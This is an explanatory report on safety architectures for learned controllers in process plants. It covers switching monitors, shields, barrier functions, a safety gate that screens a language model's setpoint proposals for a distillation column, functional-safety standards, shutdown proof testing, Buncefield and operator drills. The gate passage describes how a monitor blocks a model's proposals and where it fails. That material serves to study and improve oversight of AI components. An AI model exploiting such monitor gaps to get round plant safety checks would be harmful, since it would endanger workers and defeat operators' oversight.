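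This margin depends on the model and the measurement. If a worn valve takes five minutes to close, the level rises by 12.5 points and the tank overflows. It also overflows if the sensor reads 6 points low, because the monitor then switches at a true level of 96%. If the valve has jammed, the simple controller can't do anything.

*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) says that safe switching is limited mainly by knowledge of the recoverable region. Engineers can work out switching conditions in advance, which keeps the monitor fast. Doing the safety calculation at runtime lets the learned controller stay in charge more often, but a small onboard computer may not finish in time.

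Installing Simplex also doesn't make the simple controller independent of the learned one. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) says that engineers must still analyse shared sensors, power, processors, communication, timing and memory. For example, a monitor on the learned controller's computer could respond too late because the learned controller is using most of the processor's time.

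### Replacing unsafe actions

Shielding intervenes in individual actions and otherwise leaves the learned controller in charge. Engineers usually start with a model of how each action changes the system's state and use it to calculate how risky each action is in each state. The shield then blocks any action whose risk exceeds a chosen limit. If the tank is at 88%, for instance, the shield might let the controller hold or close the inlet valve but not open it.

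*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests this in small grid worlds, where a program has to reach a goal without stepping into lava or being caught by an opponent. In the game with an opponent, the unshielded program never learned to avoid capture effectively. The shielded program did not have to learn avoidance by trial and error, so its training could focus on the task. But the software generated the shield's model of the rules directly from the game, and nobody can generate a model of a distillation column this way.

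The shield also needs a replacement for any action it blocks. According to *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025), existing shields commonly pick a safe action at random or use a fixed fallback. Either may be safe but still leave the system in a poor position. The paper's shield simulates the safe options a few steps ahead and uses the results to choose between them.

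Wrong measurements are a more serious problem, because an action that is safe when the level is 78% may not be safe at 92%. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) therefore works from a set of possible states. If the level could be anywhere from 84% to 91%, the shield allows only actions that would be safe throughout that range. Engineers choose how often the set must contain the true state.

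If the set contains the true state 99.9% of the time and the controller acts once a second, the set could be wrong about 86 times a day. Most of these errors would do no harm, but a failed sensor could cause many in a row. Requiring more certainty makes the set larger, which leaves fewer permitted actions, possibly none.

The percentage also comes from data that may not match the plant. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) points out that operating conditions never exactly match the data engineers used to estimate the measurement errors. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey, notes that a controller's planner and its world model can share an error, which is a reason to keep the safety check separate from both.

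### Changing the action as little as possible

A control barrier function allows smaller corrections. Ames, Xu, Grizzle and colleagues published an influential version in 2017, which *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in robots and similar systems, cites. Engineers define a function h of the system's state x that is positive when the system is safely inside its limits, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. If the learned controller proposes the action u₀, a filter finds the action u that

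minimises (u − u₀)², subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a positive number that the engineers choose. The inequality limits how quickly the system may approach the edge of the safe set. Far from the edge, h is large and the controller can do almost anything. At the edge, h is zero and may not fall any further.

For the tank, let the limit be a level L of 95%, so that h = 95 − L. The inlet adds 5u points a minute, where u is the valve opening from 0 to 1, and customers draw off 1 point a minute. With α set to 0.1 per minute, the inequality becomes

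5u − 1 ≤ 0.1 × (95 − L)

At 85%, the valve may open to at most 40%. The filter leaves a 30% command from the controller unchanged and reduces a 100% command to 40%. At 95%, the valve may open to at most 20%, which is just enough to replace what the customers take.

If customers stop drawing water and the filter has no information about this, it still allows a 20% valve opening when the tank is 95% full. The level rises more and more slowly, but the tank overflows about seven minutes later. The engineers could have prevented this by assuming that nobody was drawing water, but the filter would then allow only a 20% opening when the tank is 85% full, which may not be enough when demand is high.

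A stuck sensor defeats the filter. If the sensor reads 80% whatever the true level, the filter keeps allowing an opening of 50%, and the level can rise by 1.5 points a minute until the tank overflows. The inequality also treats the valve as moving instantly, so a slow valve needs a more detailed model or a larger margin. Filters can also chatter, switching rapidly between correcting the controller and leaving it alone.

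Some newer methods estimate disturbances while the system runs, so they rely less on an exact model. *Towards Safe World Models* warns against giving all such methods the same safety label. A proof about a simplified model, a proof that holds for disturbances up to a certain size, and a successful hardware trial are different kinds of evidence.

### A neural network driving a six-tonne machine

*Synthesis of Deep Neural Networks with Safe Robust Adaptive Control* (Heydari Shahna and Mattila, 2025) tested a two-stage version of this idea on a 6,000 kg wheeled robot. A neural network for each side of the robot chose the motor speed needed to turn the wheels at a requested speed. Each network learned from a million measurements, taken a thousand times a second over about 17 minutes of driving.

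The first safety layer compares the requested speed with the measured speed. The permitted difference starts at 0.04 metres per second and soon narrows to 0.02. If the error exceeds this limit, the layer disconnects the network and hands control to a conventional adaptive controller, which is less precise but copes better with disturbances. The switch latches, so the network cannot take control again during that run. The automation in the Boeing 737 MAX, by contrast, kept reactivating after the pilots had corrected it.

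The second layer allows a larger error, roughly 0.03 to 0.04 metres per second once the machine has settled. If the adaptive controller exceeds that too, the machine shuts down.

Heydari Shahna and Mattila first tested each controller separately on a circular path, and both stayed within their limits. They then drove the combined system along an S-shaped path for three minutes. Eighty-two seconds in, they raised the motor commands by 15% to disturb it. The network's error crossed the first limit, the adaptive controller took over, and the machine was following the requested speed again about two seconds later.

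This is useful evidence that the switch works on real heavy machinery, but it comes from a single combined run with one kind of disturbance, and the shutdown layer never activated. Both layers also depend on the same speed measurement, an average from two wheels on each side of the machine. If one of the two sensors stuck at the requested speed, a real error of 0.03 metres per second would appear as 0.015 and the network would stay in control. If both sensors stuck at that speed, neither layer would react.

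The layers also check only whether the wheels turn at the requested speed. A machine that follows its instructions perfectly can still drive into someone, so it needs a separate safeguard that detects people. Heydari Shahna and Mattila say their design adheres to safety standards "to some extent", which seems fair. In *Robust Deep Learning Control with Guaranteed Performance for Safe and Reliable Robotization* (2025), the thesis that includes this work, Heydari Shahna explains that the aim was to guarantee safety without interpreting the network.

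### A safety gate for a distillation column

*Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (Rosenthal, 2026) tested a monitor that looks further ahead. Every five minutes, a large language model proposed new purity targets for the two products of a simulated distillation column. A conventional controller then adjusted the flows to meet those targets.

Before each proposal took effect, a gate copied the current state of the simulated column and ran the copy forward 30 minutes. If the copy broke any of nine limits, the gate blocked the proposal and kept the last target it had accepted. The gate contained no learned parts, and it recorded which limit the proposal would have broken and by how much.

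In 200 runs with the gate, the model made 1,839 proposals and the gate blocked 590 of them:

| Result of the block | Number |
|---|---|
| Replaced a harmful proposal with the correct target | 318 |
| Replaced the correct target with itself | 221 |
| Ended the run, because there was no earlier target to use | 51 |

Of the 590 blocks, 534 occurred because the target purity for the top product was the same as the upper limit, 99%. The conventional controller tended to settle a few hundredths of a percentage point or less above the target, so even a correct proposal broke the limit. Under one set of operating conditions, this ended all 50 runs at the first proposal.

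Only 56 blocks had another cause, so at least 262 of the 318 useful corrections also came from this coincidence. Blocking the proposal was often correct, but the gate would have blocked a good one as well. Rosenthal recommends setting the target slightly inside the limit. Engineers would then have to check how many of the harmful proposals the gate still caught.

The gate limited one serious failure. When the feed to the column increased, the ungated language model sometimes treated the disturbed purity as its new target and kept following it away from the correct value. This happened in 6 of 10 runs under one set of conditions. With the gate, the accumulated error in the worst runs fell from 11.5 to 0.8.

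However, the gate allowed the first steps of the drift, because each one was harmless for the next 30 minutes. By the time it blocked a proposal, the last accepted target had already drifted, so the gate stopped the error from growing but did not bring the column back to the correct purity within the hour. Adding one instruction to the language model's prompt prevented the failure in all 10 runs, although Rosenthal tested this on only one model.

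The gate caught every proposal that would have broken a limit within its 30-minute simulation, but this was guaranteed because it tested each proposal on an exact copy of the simulated column. In a real plant, a wrong model or a faulty sensor would be most likely to make the gate fail, and the test included neither. Conventional control handled disturbances about ten times better than the language model, though the language model was better at reaching a new operating point. For routine control of this column, leaving out the language model would have been safer than adding a gate.

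### Standards and government guidance

The main international document on learned components in safety functions is ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469. It is a technical report, so it describes methods and does not set requirements. The measures it covers include switching away from the AI when something goes wrong, as in Simplex; supervising the AI so that the system stays within safe limits, as with shields and barrier functions; and using diverse components.

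*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) explains that the report also classifies AI by its role, using six usage levels. At level A1, the AI makes automated decisions inside a safety system. At level D, the AI is outside the safety function and cannot affect it, because engineers have separated the two and constrained the AI's behaviour. Existing safety methods are enough at level D, and the AI may keep learning while in use.

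The hydrogen project chose level D. Its AI predicts where leaking gas will spread and shows this to the operators. An independent emergency shutdown uses conventional safety logic. A wrong prediction may mislead the operators, but the shutdown still works.

A learned controller that moves valves can qualify for level D only if its mistakes cannot disable or weaken the shutdown system. Even then, it may trigger the shutdown system more often. Suppose the shutdown system fails one time in a hundred. If the controller saves energy by running closer to the limits and triggers ten shutdowns a year instead of one, the expected number of failed shutdowns rises from one a century to one a decade. HSE says designers should account for such effects when an ordinary control system can place extra demands on a safety system.

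ISO and IEC are replacing the report with a series, TS 22440, which will contain requirements. The first part covers AI inside safety functions, conventional safety functions that protect against AI, and the use of AI to design safety functions, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from DIN, the German standards body. BSI, the British standards body, says the scope has not changed from the original document.

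The new series is not finished. The comment period for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which contains the series' examples, closed on 11 April 2026, and the hydrogen paper still described TS 22440 as a committee draft in October. For now, a supplier can claim to follow the 2024 report's advice, but not to meet a finished international standard on AI in safety functions.

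Regulators in some industries already prefer physics-based models in roles that matter for safety. *GURU* cites a 2024 assessment in which the US nuclear regulator expects such models in those roles.

CISA's non-binding guidance, published on 3 December 2025 with eight other agencies from the United States and six other countries, applies to operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment. One of its four principles covers oversight and failsafe practices. CISA and its partners warn that AI models can become less accurate as the process changes, but they do not exclude learned components from safety altogether. Their list of established and potential uses for local controllers includes a small trained model that helps with "maintaining a known safe state".

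A plant that used a model this way would be relying on it for safety, so the model would no longer qualify for level D. If the model can only trigger extra shutdowns, and a conventional system can still shut the plant down without it, the plant is as well protected as before even when the model misses a detection. If the model can also cancel or delay a shutdown, a single wrong output could keep the conventional system from shutting the plant down in time.

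## How emergency shutdown systems are proof-tested

A shutdown system may go unused for years before a learned controller, or anything else, pushes the plant past a limit. If its valve seizes during that time, nobody notices, because the valve normally stays open. Technicians therefore test shutdown systems at regular intervals. Without these tests, engineers would have little basis for claiming that a shutdown fails only one time in a hundred.

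### The stop button and the automatic shutdown

The term "emergency shutdown" can refer to a stop button that a person must press, or to an automatic system that closes a valve when a measurement crosses a fixed limit, whether or not anyone is watching.

Most of the reliability that process plants claim for their shutdowns comes from automatic systems. HSE's usual figure is one operator failure in ten, so a stop button reduces the risk at most tenfold. Wood's *What is Good Practice for the Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems* describes a large chemical works at Runcorn in England, where 1,120 safety functions each had to reduce a risk at least tenfold and another 140 at least a hundredfold. Under the site's rules, an alarm that relied on an operator could qualify for the tenfold group, but only an automatic trip could provide a hundredfold reduction.

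If a technician presses the stop button on a pressure vessel and the feed valve closes, the test shows that the button, wiring and valve worked, but not whether the pressure sensor works or whether the automatic shutdown would act at the right pressure. It also doesn't test an operator's decision to press the button, because the technician was following a test sheet.

### A test from sensor to valve

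IEC 61511 defines a proof test as a periodic test for dangerous hidden failures, so that a repair can restore the system to "as new" condition or close to it. A failure is dangerous if it would prevent a shutdown. A pressure transmitter stuck at an ordinary reading is both dangerous and hidden, whereas a valve that closes for no reason is disruptive but safe, and everyone notices it.

Suppose the vessel's shutdown system should close the feed valve within 10 seconds when the pressure reaches 10 bar. A full test might go like this:

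1. The technician gets a permit, tells the control room and arranges other protection for as long as the system is out of action.
2. The technician isolates the transmitter from the vessel and connects a hand pump and an accurate gauge.
3. The technician raises the pressure slowly and notes the point at which the system trips.
4. Someone times the valve and checks that it closes fully.
5. The technician writes down the results before adjusting anything.
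6. If there is a fault, the technician repairs it, repeats the test and records the new results.
7. The technician reconnects the transmitter, removes any bypass and checks that everything is back to normal.

The fifth step is easy to skip. If the system trips at 11.5 bar instead of 10, and the technician resets it and writes "pass", nobody will learn that the vessel may have lacked proper protection for months. *Proof Testing… A key performance indicator for designers and end users* (Green and Bell, 2017) therefore calls for a record of the equipment's condition when the technician found it and when they left it, and of whether the system would have worked in a real emergency.

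Good records let engineers calculate how often equipment fails. Green and Bell give the example of 750 identical devices that ran for 10 years and had 14 dangerous failures. That is one failure per 536 device-years, or about 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. The calculation also depends on accurate test equipment, so if a gauge turns out to be inaccurate, technicians have to recheck everything they tested with it since its last successful calibration.

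A real shutdown can sometimes replace a test. At Runcorn, engineers may accept one from the past year for a simple, less critical function if the records show that the whole function worked. The engineers need evidence that the valve closed or the flow stopped, not just that the system sent a command. Where the sensor gives a continuous reading, they also need evidence that the system acted at the correct setting.

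### The average probability of failure

Engineers use the rate of dangerous hidden faults and the time between tests to calculate the probability of failure on demand. Let λ be the rate of these faults per hour and T the test interval. If the equipment works at the start, the probability that it has failed after t hours is

1 − e^(−λt) ≈ λt

The approximation is good as long as λt is below about 0.1, so the probability climbs in a nearly straight line until the next test. The technician then repairs any fault and the probability drops back to zero, which gives its graph a sawtooth shape.

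An emergency could come at any point between tests, so engineers take the average:

(1/T) ∫₀ᵀ λt dt = λT/2

Green and Bell use the example of a system with λ = 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, or one dangerous hidden fault about every 71 years. There are 8,760 hours in a year, so with yearly tests the average probability of failure is

1.6 × 10⁻⁶ × 8,760 / 2 ≈ 0.007

If technicians test the same equipment only every ten years, the figure is ten times as high, 0.07, because a fault goes undetected for five years on average instead of six months. The equipment is no more likely to break in any given hour.

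The formula ignores time out of service for repairs and assumes that emergencies are rare compared with tests. HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example* states that the purpose of testing is to find dangerous faults before a real emergency exposes them. If a learned controller ran so close to the limits that it needed ten shutdowns a year, at random times, and technicians tested the shutdown system once a year, real emergencies would expose about nine in ten hidden faults before the test could.

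### Safety integrity levels

Engineers group these probabilities into four safety integrity levels, or SILs:

| Level | Average probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 times |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 times |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 times |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 times |

With yearly tests, the example system falls within SIL 2. With tests every two years, its probability of failure on demand is 0.014, which puts it in SIL 1, and it stays there even with tests every ten years. A plant could therefore lose a level by skipping a single test. The calculation gives only an upper limit on the system's level, because it covers random equipment faults but not design mistakes.

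The fault rate is also uncertain. According to *Reliability* (2024), guidance from the 61508 Association, a British industry group, rates up to three times higher or lower than the norm are not unusual, because conditions differ between plants. With yearly tests, the true figure for the example system could therefore be anywhere from about 0.002 to 0.021. The association adds that industry databases tend to overstate failure rates, which is the safer error. Even so, an engineer who calculates 0.009 and claims SIL 2 has a very thin margin.

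### Faults that the test misses

So far the calculation has assumed that a test finds every hidden fault, but the test of the pressure vessel would not. The hand pump takes the place of the vessel, so the technician would not discover a blockage in the small pipe between the vessel and the transmitter. Valve Magazine's *Are your safety instrumented systems proof tests effective* gives other examples. A technician who only watches the valve move may not notice that it leaks when closed. Without timing it, the technician may also miss that it has become too slow to prevent the accident.

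The share of dangerous hidden faults that a test finds is its coverage, C. The remaining faults stay until someone overhauls or replaces the equipment after a time M. The average probability of failure is then

C × λT/2 + (1 − C) × λM/2

Suppose yearly tests find 80% of the faults in the example system, and the rest remain for its 15-year life. The first term is 0.8 × 0.007 = 0.0056. The second is 0.2 × 0.105 = 0.021. The total is about 0.027, nearly four times the figure for a perfect test. This puts the system in SIL 1 instead of SIL 2.

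Testing more often would barely help, because the second term would still be 0.021 even if technicians repeated the same test every day. To get back to SIL 2, they would need a test that finds about 97% of the faults, or a thorough overhaul every three years. The probability of failure would also rise above the average as the system ages, to about 0.046 in its last year.

### Moving the valve part of the way

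A full test closes the valve and usually stops production, so some plants wait years for a planned shutdown to do one. In the meantime, technicians can do a partial valve test, which moves the valve a short distance and returns it to its open position. This shows that the valve is free to move, but not that it would close completely.

HSE illustrates the benefit with a valve that gets a full test only every four years:

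| Fault | Rate per year | Found by a partial test? |
|---|---|---|
| Solenoid fails to release the air holding the valve open | 0.005 | Yes |
| Valve sticks open | 0.004 | Yes |
| Valve doesn't close fully, or leaks | 0.001 | No |
| Other | 0.006 | No |

Without partial tests, the average probability of failure is 0.016 × 4 / 2 = 0.032. With a partial test every three months, it is

0.009 × 0.25 / 2 + 0.007 × 4 / 2 ≈ 0.015

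The partial tests cut the risk by more than half. Even hourly partial tests would not bring it below 0.014, because nearly all of the remaining risk comes from faults that only the full test can find. HSE chose the numbers for illustration, and a real valve could have a very different mix of faults.

### Buncefield

At the Buncefield fuel depot in England, the arrangement for testing a safety device could leave it unable to work. The most useful account is *Buncefield*, which the COMAH Competent Authority, the regulators for major accident hazards, published in 2011 after the criminal trials ended.

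On the evening of 10 December 2005, a pipeline began delivering petrol to Tank 912. The tank had a gauge that sent its level reading to the control room and operated three alarms. It also had an independent high-level switch, meant to sound a final alarm and close the valves on the incoming pipelines.

At 3:05 the next morning, the gauge stuck while the tank kept filling. All three alarms depended on the gauge, so none sounded, and the supervisors relied on alarms to know when to act. The high-level switch did not respond either. The tank overflowed about two and a half hours after the gauge stuck. More than 250,000 litres of petrol escaped, and the vapour exploded just after 6 o'clock. The explosion injured more than 40 people but killed nobody, probably because it was early on a Sunday and the neighbouring industrial estate was quiet.

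The switch used a weight inside the tank. If the tank's floating lid rose too high, it would lift the weight, which would move a magnet and trigger the shutdown. To test the switch without overfilling the tank, a technician raised a lever on the outside, which moved the magnet in the same way.

The lever could also go down. This was useful if a customer had installed the switch to detect a low level, but on Tank 912 it disabled the switch. A padlock was meant to hold the lever in the middle position between tests. Motherwell Control Systems, the contractor that installed the switch, apparently thought the padlock was only meant to prevent tampering, and did not fit it. The manufacturer, TAV Engineering, had not made the padlock's purpose clear. After periodic tests, the lever was therefore either in the position that disabled the switch or free to fall into it.

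At Buncefield, a technician could raise the switch's lever, hear the alarm, record a pass and leave the tank without its last protection. The formula λT/2 assumes that the probability of failure returns to zero after each test, but this test could raise it to 1, and testing more often would only have created more chances of that. IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, notes that operating staff disagreed with maintenance tests that showed the switch was working.

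The gauge had also stuck 14 times since the end of August. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to the top and letting it settle again, and they did not always log the fault. The operations manager did not know how often the gauge stuck. Managers never looked at the unreliable gauge and the often-disabled switch together, although, as the COMAH Competent Authority points out, the problems with each made the depot more dependent on the other.

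The supervisors' screen showed a red emergency stop button for closing the valves on the tanks, but nobody had ever connected it. Several supervisors did not know this, and Motherwell's staff never tested the button, although pressing it once would have exposed the problem. A working button still might not have prevented the overflow, since no alarm had warned the supervisors that the tank was too full.

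The Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board's *Recommendations on the design and operation of fuel storage sites* (2007) called for depots to review their proof testing as a priority, and for automatic overfill protection that is separate from the gauge and does not need a person to act. HSE's *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2009), produced by a joint group of regulators, companies and trade unions, made fully automatic protection to SIL 1 the benchmark for large petrol tanks. TAV added a pin that stops the lever from dropping below the middle position. The pin is better than a warning about the padlock because it works even if the technician has never read the instructions.

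### What the regulator finds in practice

Buncefield was an extreme case, but incomplete tests are a problem at other sites too. HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry*, guidance for its inspectors, explains why companies' tests sometimes miss hidden faults.

Some equipment can be used only once, such as a canister that releases powder to suppress an explosion, so testing it uses it up. Other components cannot be tested in the usual way while the process is running, or testing them would expose workers to high pressure or toxic material. Some faults cannot be tested for directly at all. In any of these cases, a company can still look for indirect evidence or replace the part regularly, but it should not calculate the risk as though the test were complete.

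HSE also finds that the test method may be inadequate, particularly where a system has spare channels. Suppose a plant has two shutdown valves in the same pipe, either of which can stop the flow. A technician triggers a shutdown, sees the flow stop and records a pass. If one valve was stuck open, the plant now depends entirely on the other without anyone knowing. Operations Engineer's *Testing of safety systems* therefore recommends testing every path through the system separately.

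The timing of the tests matters as well. If each valve has the fault rate from the earlier example and faults are independent, the probability that both have failed after t hours is about (λt)². When technicians test both valves on the same day each year, this averages

λ²T²/3 ≈ 0.000065

which is a third more than engineers would get by simply squaring 0.007. Both valves are most likely to have failed at the same time, just before the test. If technicians instead test one valve in January and the other in July, the average falls to about 0.000041.

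Faults shared by both valves matter much more than this improvement. If one fault in ten is shared, such faults add about 0.0007. The 61508 Association recommends that technicians who find a fault in one channel immediately check the others for the same fault. With two valves tested alternately, technicians would then look for shared faults every six months instead of every year, which would halve the contribution of those faults.

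### What proof tests cannot find

A proof test compares equipment with its specification, so it can't reveal that the specification is wrong. Suppose years of corrosion have weakened a vessel so that it can burst at 9 bar, but engineers never lowered the 10-bar shutdown limit. The system will trip at 10 bar in every test, and the technician will correctly record a pass.

Technicians can test only the safeguards that exist. If nobody considered that the controller might empty a vessel and let its pump run dry, there will be no low-level shutdown and no entry for it on the test schedule. Engineers have to find such gaps by reassessing the hazards, especially after changing the process or the controller.

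Design errors are a particular problem because every unit has them from the start. All of TAV's switches with the same lever had the same weakness, and a hundred of them could have passed the test on the same day. The formula λT/2 does not cover such errors, because they do not appear at random over the years and restoring a unit to "as new" condition leaves the error in place.

A yearly proof test of a learned controller might reveal a failing computer or a corrupted file, but it would reveal an error from training only if the test included readings that provoke it. A frozen controller, one that no longer learns, does not wear out or change its responses, so engineers could have found the error with the same readings before the controller moved a valve.

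## Whether an operator can be tested like a shutdown valve

A plant that relies on an operator to stop a learned controller needs evidence that the operator will succeed, just as it needs evidence that a shutdown valve will close. Technicians get that evidence for the valve by testing it. Some plants test their operators too, but passing a test is weaker evidence that an operator will succeed than that a valve will close.

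HSE's figures for an operator are one failure in ten typically and one in a hundred at best. A plant that claims the better figure has to keep monitoring and reviewing its alarms, instructions and training. It must also treat the alarm and the operator together as a safety system and design that system to SIL 1 or SIL 2.

Guidance that HSE cites for such alarms requires each one to look different from all others and stay in view while it is active. The written response must be "simple, obvious and invariant", and the plant must verify its claims about the operator's workload and performance. A high-level alarm with one correct response can meet these conditions, but strange valve movements by a learned controller cannot.

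The figure of one in ten also excludes equipment failures. If the alarm fails 2% of the time and the operator fails to respond to 10% of the alarms that sound, the combination fails 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.1 = 11.8% of the time.

### What a plant has to do to claim one in ten

Bridges and colleagues reject the belief, held by some companies, that a written procedure and a training course entitle them to the figure. They compare this to claiming a failure rate for equipment that nobody has checked. They want each alarm to have a troubleshooting guide that covers the immediate action, how to decide whether the alarm is real, and how to find and fix the cause. Everyone who might be on duty needs training, including those who cover for illness and holidays. The plant then has to show that operators succeed often enough, keep the records, and audit the arrangement after a year and typically every five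 years after that.

Drills at the plant itself are the strongest evidence, but engineers often calculate a figure instead. In the method that Bridges and colleagues use, the probability of failure is

0.0008 × [(250/n)^0.6 + 0.4 × (n/1000)²] × multipliers

where n is the number of times a year that an operator practises the response or carries it out for real. The multipliers cover conditions such as fatigue, stress and poor instructions. With one practice a year and good conditions throughout, the result is 0.022. But Bridges and colleagues consider it normal in the process industries for procedures to be no more than 75% accurate, and they give such procedures a multiplier of 20. That raises the result to 0.44, which is far too high to count the operator as a safeguard. Monthly practice would bring it just below 0.1, until the engineer added the multiplier of 2 for the slight fatigue that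 they also consider normal.

Stack and Delanoy's *Evaluating Human Response to An Alarm for LOPA or Safety Studies* describes a Dow Chemical method for checking whether one failure in ten is a reasonable claim. The check should take about 15 minutes. They do not offer it as support for a claim of one failure in a hundred.

The results can vary widely depending on who does the calculation. *Assessment of HRA Method Predictions against Operating Crew Performance* (2016) compares human reliability analysts' predictions with how licensed nuclear crews performed in simulators. In the American part, nine teams assessed the same tasks. Their estimates for a single task typically differed by a factor of 10 to 30, and for the easiest task by a factor of about 1,000. Nearly all the methods seemed to underestimate how often crews would fail the hardest task. Bridges and colleagues largely base their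 method on SPAR-H, which gave less consistent results than some of the others, though only two or three teams used each method.

A drill also takes about 15 minutes, so there is little reason to prefer the calculation where a drill is possible.

### Ninety-eight drills without a failure

Bridges and colleagues report drills for 12 alarm responses, held on all shifts at three chemical companies. A supervisor or engineer picked an operator at random, usually with little warning, and handed over a card describing an alarm and stating the time allowed. The operator then went to carry out the response while the supervisor timed it.

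The companies ran 98 drills, between 5 and 12 for each alarm, and every operator took the correct action in time. Average response times ranged from 2.2 to 7.0 minutes, and the operators had 10, 15 or 30 minutes to respond. The slowest average was for a low level in a compressor drum, and it was less than half of the 15 minutes available.

These results are good but not recent. *LOPA and Human Reliability* (Bridges and Clark, 2011) had already reported the same 98 drills, from plants in Texas, Alberta and Malaysia. Both papers come from a consultancy that advises companies on this kind of work, and both describe the published figures as a sample of the sites' data.

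The more serious limitation, which both papers acknowledge, is that the drills did not test detection. Operators received a card about the high temperature, so they did not have to notice it themselves. This is like testing a shutdown system's valve without testing its pressure sensor.

Suppose operators respond correctly to 97% of the problems they notice, but notice only 80% of them. They then fail in

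0.20 + 0.80 × 0.03 ≈ 0.22

of cases, and nearly all of those failures would be invisible in a drill with cards. Staff at the three sites saw the problem themselves. They suggested using simulators to test detection and diagnosis, and making the drills more stressful and surprising.

### How much a clean record proves

If operators fail with probability p, the chance that they pass n independent drills in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence:

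p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Drills without a failure | Highest compatible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 98 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |

The Canadian company ran five drills for each of its 12 alarms. Operators who failed one time in four would have passed all five drills for a given alarm 24% of the time. Supporting a claim that operators fail at most one time in ten on a particular alarm takes 29 drills without a failure, and none of the alarms had that many. To support a claim of one in a hundred, a plant with 20 operators, each doing one drill a year for that alarm, would need 15 years without a failure.

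The drills support a much better figure if engineers can pool all 98, but pooling assumes that the alarms are about equally difficult. The staff who ran the drills thought they were, because operators responded to different alarms in much the same way. Bridges and Clark use pooling to reduce the number of drills. In their example, 20 operators and 130 alarms make 2,600 combinations, and testing each once a year would take about 22 hours per operator. Testing a random sample of 131 would take about one hour per operator. If operators failed eight or more of those drills, the plant could no longer claim the figure for any of the alarms.

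Real emergencies are also more stressful than drills, so Bridges and colleagues recommend doubling the failure rate that the drills show. Their own drills showed no failures, so doubling the rate leaves it at zero. Doubling the upper limit, from 3% to 6%, would be better. That would still be below one in ten, but it covers only the part of the job that starts when someone hands over a card.

### What happens when the instruments mislead

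Pooling looks less safe in the light of the nuclear simulator research. Crews faced plain versions of several faults and versions in which readings were missing or wrong:

| Task | Failures with good readings | Failures with missing or wrong readings |
|---|---|---|
| Shut off a leaking relief valve within five minutes | 0 of 7 crews | 7 of 7 crews |
| Find and isolate the steam generator with a burst tube | 1 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
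| Start emergency cooling before the steam generators run dry | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

In the relief valve test, each crew had closed the valve, but it stayed partly open. All seven crews whose indicator wrongly showed "closed" failed, which implies a failure rate of at least 65% at 95% confidence. None of the seven whose indicator correctly showed "open" failed, which implies a rate of at most 35% at the same confidence. Even with so few crews, the two ranges do not overlap, so an average over both groups would not describe either one.

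In the cooling test, the crews had instructions to start emergency cooling when the water level fell below 12% in two of the three steam generators. Two of the gauges stuck slightly above 12% while the generators emptied. A learned controller that relied on a stuck sensor would put its operator in a similar position.

The criteria for success were stricter than in many safety assessments, and some crews that missed a deadline completed the task later. All seven crews that were too late to stop the steam generators from running dry started emergency cooling within the next 25 minutes. The failure counts are therefore not estimates of how often a nuclear plant would have an accident.

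Bye (2018), in *Informing HRA by Empirical Data, Halden Reactor Project Lessons Learned*, writes that these tests are better at exposing a high failure rate than at proving a low one. When all 14 crews succeed, the true failure rate could be one in 100 or one in 100,000. Bye, who works at the Norwegian research project that ran the international tests, quotes its conclusion that the data give no strong evidence for rates much below 5 to 10%, which is roughly the rate usually claimed for an operator.

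### Testing whether people notice

Airports test whether screeners notice threats during ordinary work. Software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the scan of a passenger's bag, and the screener soon finds out whether they caught it. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, report that screeners at one European airport detected 88% of these images. Earlier studies found rates between about 80% and 90%. At many airports under European Union rules, screeners who fall below a minimum rate must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

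These people's main task is to look for threats, and they still miss about one in eight. A plant operator who missed the same share of silent failures would exceed the allowance of one in ten, even if they responded correctly to every failure they noticed.

In laboratory tests with faults planted in automation, the share of faults people responded to ranged from about a third in one of Parasuraman's groups to 85.5% in Wang and colleagues' driving simulator, so there is no general detection rate that a plant could apply to its own operators.

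American nuclear operators take their yearly tests in a simulator, so they have to notice and interpret the alarms as well as respond to them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)'s inspection rules, *Licensed Operator Requalification Program and Licensed Operator Performance* (2025), direct inspectors to check that the simulator behaves like the plant, that the questions stay secret and that the same scenarios do not come up too often. Crews that fail must retrain and pass another examination. If more than 20% of a plant's crews fail, the NRC records a deficiency.

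Process plants could copy most of this. But the examination shows that crews are competent and does not measure how often they would fail. At a plant with five crews, one crew could fail every year without the plant exceeding the 20% threshold.

### Why people do better in tests

Unlike a shutdown valve, an operator usually knows when a test is under way, and may read the screens more carefully that day than during an ordinary night shift.

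*A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress* describes an experiment in which Casner and colleagues gave 18 pilots three emergencies that pilots train for: a stall, a sudden change of wind near the ground and an engine failure on take-off. The pilots responded more slowly and less correctly when the emergency came as a surprise. In *The Effect of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance*, Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017) had 20 airline pilots practise recovering from a stall in predictable exercises. The pilots then had significantly more trouble following parts of the procedure when they did not expect a stall than when they did. Both results suggest that drills on a published timetable overstate how well operators would respond to an unexpected emergency.

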